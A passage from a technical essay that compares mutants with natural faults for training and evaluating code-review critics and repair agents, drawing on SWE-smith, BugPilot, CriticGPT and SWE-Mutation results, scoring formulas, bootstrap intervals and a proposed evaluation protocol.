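An experiment with coding agents is more favourable to mutants. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of putting bugs into real Python projects, using 1,000 bugs of each kind. A language model wrote an issue text for each bug, describing the problem as a user might report it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to repair the bugs. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each kind, using up to 507 successful runs per kind to keep the amount of training data equal. They tested the resulting agents on the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified.

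| Source of the training bugs | Real issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Real changes that a model reverted | 9.2% (±1.7) |
| Functions that a model rewrote from their descriptions | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Rule-based edits | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Bugs that a model inserted on request | 5.7% (±1.5) |

The 0.6-point difference between reverted changes and rule-based edits is three issues out of 500. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval for the difference, from about 4 points in favour of reverted changes to 3 points in favour of rule-based edits. The experiment therefore gives no sign that rule-based edits are worse, but it could easily have missed a disadvantage that reduced the agent's repairs by a third.

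The cap on training data also hid the fact that the rules yielded more successful runs from the same number of bugs. Claude repaired 745 of the 1,000 rule-based bugs but only 557 of the reverted changes. Some rule-based bugs were larger than ordinary mutants because the tool could apply several edits to a function. The median rule-based bug in the full dataset changed five lines.

A repair agent has an easier start than a critic. The issue text describes the symptom, so the agent never has to decide whether the program is faulty. It can also run the code. From successful repair runs, it learns to find the relevant code, reproduce the problem, make a change and check the result. Much of that procedure is the same whether the bug is a swapped sign or a misunderstood requirement.

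In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the type of bug fixed and varied the information Claude received when producing the training runs. An agent trained on runs with model-written issue texts tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 test runs. An agent trained on runs in which Claude had received a failing test did so in 127. Claude had less need to write its own reproduction when it already had a test, so the smaller model trained on those runs also learned to do this less often.

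Agents also did better when their training runs came from more projects. The team tested this by drawing 700 rule-based runs from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, keeping the total fixed. Someone training a critic could reasonably spread the mutants over many codebases for the same reason, though nobody has confirmed that the benefit carries over to critics.

### Unintended and deliberate bugs

The poor result for bugs inserted on request suggests that a model's deliberate mistakes differ from its accidental ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared the two. They told a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to a project while preserving its existing behaviour. If an existing test then failed, they kept the result as an unintended bug. Separately, they told the agent to insert a bug on purpose.

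The team first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs of bugs from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, a collection of reverted commits. They then trained the model further on about 1,200 more repairs of a single kind.

| Additional training bugs | Real issues resolved, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| More SWE-smith bugs | 50.5% |
| More reverted commits | 50.7% |
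| Unintended bugs | 51.9% |

Training on the unintended bugs did better, but the gain over no extra training was only about ten issues out of 500. A 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way did not improve, and its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on unintended bugs did raise that model's score slightly, to 42.2%.

Any benefit from the unintended bugs could come from their difficulty or variety rather than their origin. They involved changes to an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.2 for SWE-smith bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41% of them, compared with 66% of SWE-smith bugs. SWE-smith also mixes rule-based edits with bugs written by language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mutants.

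The deliberate bugs were less varied, and most involved inconsistent state or accidental changes to shared data. This might be expected, since the prompt had suggested shared references, global state and hidden changes to objects. The result is stronger evidence against building a training set from one bug-writing prompt than against deliberate bugs in general.

### Earlier detectors trained on seeded bugs

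The transfer problem had already appeared in smaller neural bug detectors. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022), a model trained to find wrongly used variables was nearly perfect on randomly seeded bugs, but its catch rate fell by 56% when the researchers replaced the seeded bugs in the test set with real ones. When they then added enough correct code to imitate real projects, only 3% of its warnings were right. The 3% figure is partly due to the rarity of real bugs, which would hurt any detector that raises false alarms, but the catch rate fell because the real bugs differed from the seeded ones.

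### Mixing mutants with natural faults

The same researchers also tested whether training on a few real bugs could restore the lost performance. They had about 150,000 seeded bugs of each type, but only 626 real wrong-variable bugs and 872 real wrong-operator bugs to train on. The table gives precision, the share of warnings that were right, followed by the catch rate. All the tests used real bugs among a realistic amount of correct code.

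| Training data | Wrong variable | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded bugs only | 3% / 35% | 10% / 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 48% / 26% |
| Both mixed together | 6% / 24% | 13% / 42% |
| Seeded bugs, then seeded bugs among much more correct code | 36% / 6% | 27% / 6% |
| Seeded bugs, then real bugs among much more correct code | 65% / 14% | 52% / 44% |

Training on seeded bugs and then on real ones gave the best balance between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms. A detector trained this way found far more wrong-operator bugs than one trained only on real bugs, with slightly higher precision, so training on seeded bugs had helped it find real ones. But realistic proportions of correct code weren't enough by themselves. When both stages used seeded bugs, the detector raised fewer false alarms but found only 6% of the real bugs of either type.

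Mixing everything together worked poorly, probably because the seeded bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 150 to 1. A trainer could give natural faults more weight in a mixture, but it is simpler to train the critic on plentiful mutants first, then on natural faults with a realistic share of correct programs. This order is a sensible starting point for a modern critic, but it is unproven because the evidence comes from old models and small, localised bugs.

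More synthetic data can also lower performance. Eslamloo and Roy cite earlier work in which pretraining on a full synthetic set sometimes did so, and in which synthetic bugs chosen for their closeness to real ones worked better than a larger unfiltered set. But in BugPilot, training the repair agents on all the sources together raised the larger model to 54.6% and the smaller one to 45.3%, though that run also used more data than the others.

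Training on natural faults doesn't guarantee transfer either. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, trained a model to detect security vulnerabilities in one collection of real code. Its score fell from 0.776 on held-out code from that collection to 0.519 on a separate, manually checked benchmark. The team found extensive duplication and mislabelling in public collections, which a model can exploit without learning to recognise vulnerabilities. Adding model-written examples to a cleaner training set raised the score on the benchmark from 0.767 to 0.874, but that gain is hard to interpret because the same generator had supplied some of the benchmark's examples.

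A trainer who ends training on natural faults should still take them from several projects or models, and test the critic on faults from other projects or models. Mohsin and colleagues obtained gains using both mutants and an agent's own failed attempts, which is some encouragement for mixing the two in modern systems, though nobody knows how much the mutants contributed.

### Why the results disagree

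The results from the probe and the repair agents can both be right because they reflect different abilities. The probe has to rank programs by correctness without a symptom to guide it or a way to run the code, whereas the agent starts with a symptom and needs a reliable way of working. The agent can learn that way of working from rule-based bugs even if they don't look natural. This difference seems the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement, and it makes SWE-smith's encouraging result weak evidence about critics.

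The tests also contain different kinds of faults. Most of the code in a real project works, and the average repair in SWE-bench Verified touches only 1.2 files. A mutated project is fairly similar. A model's failed BigCodeBench attempt may be a new program built on a wrong idea that no small edit would correct. Training on mutants could therefore prepare a critic well for reviewing small changes to mature code but poorly for judging complete solutions.

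Limits of the experiments could account for the rest. The probe fitted on natural failures may have gained accuracy from stylistic cues, which would exaggerate the drop in performance from using mutants. The repair agents solved so few issues that a substantial drop could have gone unnoticed.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would train several critics from the same current model and vary only the faulty programs. One critic would train on mutants changed in a single place, another on the model's own failed attempts, and a third on mutants followed by failed attempts. All would see the same tasks and correct programs, the same number of faulty programs, and the same rewards. The correct programs should include the model's successful attempts as well as reference programs, so that the critics can't use style to tell correct programs from faulty ones.

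The researchers would test every critic on natural faults in unseen tasks, including code from a different model. They would adjust each critic's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, because otherwise a critic could appear to improve just by flagging more programs. If C₀ is the catch rate before training, Cₘ the rate after training on mutants and Cₙ the rate after training on natural failures, the share of the benefit that mutants provide is

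(Cₘ − C₀) / (Cₙ − C₀).

If the rates are 40%, 55% and 60%, mutants provide 15 of the 20 percentage points gained from natural failures, or 75% of the benefit. This ratio is useful only if natural failures produce a clear gain, since a tiny denominator would make it meaningless.

Each critic should come in two versions, one that answers immediately and one that traces the code before its verdict. The researchers should also train repair agents on the same faults. The explanations then predict different results:

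| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Mutants teach the critic to recognise edits | Training on mutants falls well behind for immediate verdicts, but much less when the critic traces first |
| Mutants leave out important kinds of fault | It falls behind on wrong algorithms and large misreadings in both versions, but not on small slips |
| Style inflated the results for natural failures | The advantage of natural failures shrinks once the correct programs come from the same model |
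| Repair depends less on realistic faults than judgement does | Mutants work as well as natural failures for repair agents, but not for critics |

For changes to large projects, the researchers could add faults from a generator like the one Chen and colleagues trained on reversed bug fixes. They should also run a version with ten times as many mutants as natural failures. Mutants are easy to produce in large numbers, so they could be the better choice in practice even if a critic learns less from each one.

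The test needs many hard faults. If critics catch about 60% of faults and are tested on independent samples, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between them takes roughly 1,500 natural faults per critic. Testing every critic on the same faults would usually reduce that number. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Recent models also have little room to improve on easy faults. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models, some released in 2026, without any special training, on reviewing hardware designs. Across the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 natural faults and 9 of 504 mutants. A training experiment with models this strong would need natural faults that they often miss, or every critic would score close to the maximum whatever it had trained on.

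## Measuring a critic with mutants

Without that experiment, a critic's results on mutants can't replace its results on natural faults. Results on mutants can still show which of two critics is better at finding small faults, or whether a new version of a critic has got worse. But the share of mutants that a critic flags isn't enough for either comparison, because a critic can raise it by guessing.

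### A mutation score for critics

A test suite has to pass on the reference program before anyone counts the mutants it kills. An evaluator can hold a critic to the same standard by also showing it each mutant's *twin*, the same program without the mutation. The critic should also name the actual fault, since a flag with the wrong reason sends a programmer to the wrong place. Suppose the test set has M killed mutants and R twins. If the critic flags H of the mutants for the right reason and also flags A of the twins, then

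mutation score = H / M, and false alarm rate = A / R.

Every killed mutant of a correct program has a fault, so a perfect critic can score 100%.

*POSTCONDBENCH* applies a similar rule to postconditions. A set of postconditions counts as complete only if the correct program satisfies it and every mutant violates it. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of Python methods and 43% of Java methods. An evaluator could likewise count the programs for which a critic accepts the correct version and catches every mutant. That score falls as the number of mutants per program rises, so it is comparable only between test sets with the same number of mutants per program.

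A critic can flag a faulty mutant for the wrong reason. Suppose it reads the less-than mutant of `largest` and objects that the code crashes on an empty list. The flag agrees with the label because the mutant is faulty, but the specification excludes empty lists, and the critic could make the same objection to the twin.

The false alarm rate gives a rough idea of how many catches are luck. Suppose a critic makes an unfounded complaint about a share a of correct programs, and does so equally often when it has missed a mutant's real fault. If it truly finds a share t of the faults, it flags a share c = t + (1 − t)a of the mutants, so

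t = (c − a) / (1 − a).

With a = 20%, a critic that flags 90% of the mutants has found about 87.5% of the faults. A critic that flags 30% has found only 12.5%, so it flagged more than half of those mutants by chance.

Checking the critic's reasons directly is better, either by running its counterexample or by comparing its explanation with the known edit. McAleese and colleagues showed human graders a description of the inserted bug and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the critique pointed it out. The graders agreed with one another more on this question than on others, such as whether a critique contained nitpicks.

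Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. An evaluator should cap the number of findings per program or count the false ones. Otherwise, a critic could get credit for finding the real bug by listing twenty possibilities.

### What a flag is worth

A test set with one twin per mutant is half faulty and, as noted earlier, a critic's flags are less reliable where faults are rarer. If a share π of programs is faulty, the share of flags that are right is

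πc / (πc + (1 − π)a).

The table applies this to 1,000 programs and a critic that catches 90% of faulty programs and flags 20% of correct ones.

| Share of programs with a fault | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| One in five | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| One in twenty | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The critic is equally good in every row. For 82% of its flags to be correct when one program in twenty is faulty, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 1% without missing any more faults.

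A small test set can't confirm a rate that low. A critic that wrongly flags 3% of correct programs has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 twins, yet only 61% of its flags would be right. Making more mutants doesn't help, because ten mutants of each of 100 programs still have only 100 different twins. The evaluator needs more correct programs, which can include other solutions to the same tasks.

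### Redundant mutants

Some mutants add little to a test set because others already cover them. Mutant A *subsumes* mutant B if at least one input kills A and every input that kills A also kills B. In `largest`, an input kills the mutant that skips the second number only if that number is larger than all the others. The less-than mutant also returns a wrong answer on every such list, so a tester who has killed the skipping mutant learns nothing new by killing the less-than one.

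One of the eight mutants of `largest` described earlier is equivalent to the original. Of the other seven, three subsume the remaining four: the one that skips the second number, the one that ignores the first, and the one that always returns 0. A suite containing only `[1, 2, 3]` kills four of the seven, a score of 57%, but only one of the three subsuming mutants, a score of 33%.

*Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) showed how to efficiently reduce a set of mutants relative to a given set of tests. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) describes a Java tool that finds redundant mutants. The tool records which tests kill each mutant and groups mutants killed by exactly the same tests. The tester then keeps one mutant from each group that no other group subsumes. In a small example, a method that multiplies by repeated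 addition has eight mutants, two of them equivalent, and a single mutant can represent the other six.

A project description on the University of Skövde's page *Birgitta Lindström* cites work that found that at least 90%, and sometimes up to 99%, of mutants were redundant. Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016) warned in *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment* that redundant mutants distort experiments by "artificially inflating the apparent ability of a test technique to detect faults".

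These results don't carry over directly to a critic that reads code, because it may recognise one of two mutants that behave identically and miss the other.

However, easy mutants inflate a critic's score too. Suppose every critic catches the same 700 of 1,000 mutants. If one critic catches 50% of the other 300 and another catches 70%, their overall scores are 85% and 91%. The 20-point difference on the harder mutants shrinks to 6 points overall.

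An evaluator can report one score for all the mutants and another for only those that no other mutant subsumes, but the second shouldn't replace the first. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of grading test suites against real faults and found that the ordinary mutation score and the score on subsuming mutants were the best measures. They didn't study critics, but their result is a reason not to dismiss the ordinary score.

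### Intervals by program

Mutants of one program share its task, its names and most of its text. A critic that misunderstands the task may miss them all, so ten mutants of one program provide less evidence than one mutant from each of ten programs. If the results for two mutants of the same program have a correlation of ρ, then n mutants, with m from each program, are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

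independent ones. With 100 programs, ten mutants from each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 mutants are worth about 270. For a score of 80%, the 95% interval is then about ±4.8 percentage points, instead of the ±2.5 points for 1,000 independent mutants. Taking two mutants from each of 500 programs would be worth about 770 independent mutants for the same number of judgements.

Repeated twins cause the same problem. Bottman and Oblomkov's 337 correct test programs included at most 181 different ones. If a critic always gives the same answer to identical copies, the largest possible standard error of its false alarm rate is at least 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 337 independent programs.

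A *bootstrap* produces an interval without an estimate of the correlation. It draws new samples from the test set many times and measures how much the score varies. The important detail is to draw whole programs, each with all its mutants:

```python
def interval(programs, rounds=10_000):
    scores = []
    for _ in range(rounds):
        sample = random.choices(programs, k=len(programs))
        caught = sum(p.caught for p in sample)
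        total = sum(p.mutants for p in sample)
        scores.append(caught / total)
    scores.sort()
    return scores[int(0.025 * rounds)], scores[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

To compare two critics, the evaluator should run both on the same programs and calculate the difference between their scores in each bootstrap round. This removes much of the noise, because both critics are scored on the same hard programs. If many of the programs come from the same project, each round should draw whole projects instead of individual programs.

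### Scores by operator and difficulty

A critic's overall score depends on the mix of mutants in the test set. Suppose a critic catches 95% of changed operators and 60% of deleted statements. It scores 88% on a test set where 80% of the mutants are changed operators and the rest are deletions, but about 71% if 70% are deletions. Readers who have a separate score for each mutation operator can see that the critic is weak on deletions and calculate a total for the mix of faults they expect in their own code.

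In *Mutant Quality Indicators*, Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon warn that the choice of mutants can change a study's conclusions. They analyse properties such as how hard a mutant is to kill. One way to measure this is to generate many permitted inputs and count how often the mutant gives a wrong answer. On random lists of five different numbers, the less-than mutant of `largest` always fails, the one that returns the last number fails 80% of the time, and the one that skips the second number fails 20%. An evaluator could report separate scores for mutants that fail on more than half of the inputs, on 5% to 50%, and on fewer than 5%.

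A test set made up of mutants that an existing critic missed is biased against that critic. A rival of equal ability will score higher on it just because it makes different mistakes. Failure rate is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a mutant that rarely fails may still be easy to spot by reading.

### Estimating the faults that remain

Programmers were planting faults to measure reviewers before any working mutation testing tool existed. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg described planting errors in a program to train and motivate the people testing it. He borrowed the idea from an air-defence system that showed radar operators false targets to keep them alert. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM used planted faults to estimate how many natural ones a program still had, a technique called *error seeding*.

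Suppose someone plants S faults in a copy of a program, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural faults. If they find both kinds at the same rate, the program originally had about

N = n × S / s

natural faults. An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* has 100 seeded faults, of which testers find 73, along with 219 natural ones. The estimate is 219/0.73 = 300, which leaves 81 natural faults to find.

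Mutants make error seeding easy, and a critic can take the place of the testers. If the critic finds 90 of 100 mutants and 9 natural faults, the formula gives an estimate of 10 natural faults in all, so one remains. This assumes the critic catches natural faults at the same 90% rate as mutants. If it catches only 45% of them, there are about 20 natural faults, and about 11 remain.

The critic reports 90 mutants and 9 natural faults in both cases, so the counts can't be used to tell them apart. If the critic catches a share cₛ of seeded faults and cₙ of natural ones, the estimate is on average about cₙ/cₛ times the true number. The estimate is therefore too low, and the program looks safer than it is, exactly when seeded faults are easier to catch than natural ones. This was the case in Mahmud's hardware reviews, where models missed natural faults three times as often as mutants.

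An evaluator can correct the estimate by measuring cₙ on known natural faults. However, the corrected estimate can still be too low, because faults that somebody has already found may be easier to find than those still hidden.

### Inserted and natural bugs at OpenAI

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much the source of the test faults can matter. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, and tested it on two sets of bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. For the first set, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained natural mistakes that a person had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers.

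The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average than the natural ones, whereas the usual worry is that seeded faults are too easy to find and too minor. This isn't surprising, since the contractors were trying to fool a critic and somebody had already caught every natural bug in the set. An error-seeding estimate based on these inserted bugs could be too high.

On the inserted bugs, graders preferred the models' critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and the models caught substantially more bugs. On the natural bugs, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The smaller margin doesn't prove that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs than inserted ones, because the human reviewers were probably better at finding the natural ones.

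Before the researchers added a search procedure that produced longer critiques, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. On natural bugs, it could even be less thorough than ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Testing it only on inserted bugs would have overestimated its progress.

The inserted bugs were still useful for training. On natural bugs, CriticGPT made fewer false claims and fewer omissions than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both sets, although the researchers checked this only with automated grading.

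Both test sets contained only faulty programs, so neither could show how often CriticGPT raises false alarms on correct code. Another experiment gives some idea, though most of the answers it used weren't code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. The critiques were useful here, but most didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

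CriticGPT dates from 2024, so its scores don't describe current models. But any critic could improve more on the faults it was trained on than on others, as CriticGPT did.

### Scoring model-written tests with SWE-Mutation

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to grade test suites that language models write. The benchmark has 2,636 mutants for 800 reported bugs, 500 of them in Python projects and the rest in nine other languages. A model has to write a test suite for a bug or improve an inadequate one.

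An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 makes the mutants by editing the correct repair. Its strategies fall into five groups and include removing the check for an empty input and making a method fail the second time it runs. A mutant must compile and fail at least one of the project's tests for the original bug. The system then has a model write ten test suites for each bug and keeps the half of the mutants that evade the most suites, provided each evades more than three.

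The *verified reproduction rate* is the share of bugs for which the model's suite fails on the original bug and passes on the correct repair. The *relative detection rate* is the share of mutants that the model's suite kills, leaving out any that the project's existing suite caught. The second measure is worth using for critics too, because programmers need critics most for the faults that tests miss.

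When the models wrote a suite from scratch using a simple agent program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 killed 64% of the mutants, but its suite met both conditions for only 30% of the bugs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 36% and 10%. As defined, the detection rate doesn't explicitly require a suite to pass on the correct repair before its kills count. Some of these kills may come from tests that also reject correct code, so the two rates need to be read together.

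Sun and colleagues also graded the same models with mutants from Cosmic Ray's fixed operators and with mutants that a model wrote from a few examples.

| Source of the mutants | Average detection rate | Lowest and highest of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators | 71% | 56% and 75% |
| Model shown a few examples | 55% | 35% and 70% |
| Agent | 40% | 26% and 64% |

Six of the seven models scored between 72% and 75% on the mutants from fixed operators, so those mutants hardly separated them. The agent's mutants did separate the models, but they had passed a filter that removed the easy ones, and the benchmark's description mentions no such filter for the fixed-operator mutants. Some of the drop from 71% to 40% therefore comes from selection, and it is unclear how well the fixed-operator mutants would have separated the models after the same filtering.

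The team repeated the test-repair task with mutants from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder to check whether using Claude to make the original mutants had favoured Claude models. No model's detection rate changed by more than 1.5 points, and the rankings stayed nearly the same. The same check is worth running for anyone who tests critics on model-written mutants.

The team also calculated bootstrap intervals by resampling whole bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate of 81% on the repair task had an interval of about ±1.8 percentage points. That is no wider than the interval for 1,664 independent mutants, which is surprising because all the mutants of a bug share one test suite. The 500 Python bugs come from only 11 projects, so resampling whole projects would be a stricter test of whether the ranking holds on other projects.

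### An evaluation protocol

Mutants are well suited to controlled comparisons, because the evaluator can hold everything constant except the critic. Claims about real use need natural faults.

| Claim | Test data | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| One critic finds small faults better than another | The same new mutants and twins for both | Difference in mutation score and in false alarm rate |
| An update has not made a critic worse | A fixed set of mutants and twins | Faults newly missed and false alarms newly raised |
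| A critic finds a given share of real faults | Natural faults from the kind of code it will review | Catch rate, with the reason checked |
| A given share of its flags are right | A random sample of that code, mostly correct | Share of flags that reviewers confirm |

For the comparison, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose several hundred programs that neither critic has trained on, from many projects.
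2. Make two or three mutants of each, spread over operators and levels of difficulty, and confirm each with a permitted counterexample.
3. Show every mutant and twin separately, in random order, with its specification and the same limit on findings.
4. Count a catch only if the critic names the actual fault.
5. Report the scores overall, by operator and by difficulty, with intervals by program.

The regression test can reuse the same mutants for every version of the critic. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator should run each version several times before treating a newly missed fault as a regression. Developers who keep adjusting a critic to pass a fixed set will eventually overfit it to those mutants. A second set, made from different programs and hidden from them, can reveal this.

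The natural-fault set can be smaller, but its size limits how precisely it can measure the critic's catch rate. With 200 independent faults and a catch rate of 60%, the 95% interval is about ±7 points. Faults found only when the code failed in use are especially valuable because reviewers and tests had missed them.

To measure what share of a critic's flags are right, the evaluator should run it on ordinary code and have people check each flag without knowing which critic raised it. These people should also examine some of the programs the critic passed, since otherwise any faulty programs among them will be counted as correct. If a new version does better on mutants but not on natural faults, its developers shouldn't claim that it reviews real code better. They can then sort the natural faults it missed by kind to see which kinds the mutants lack.
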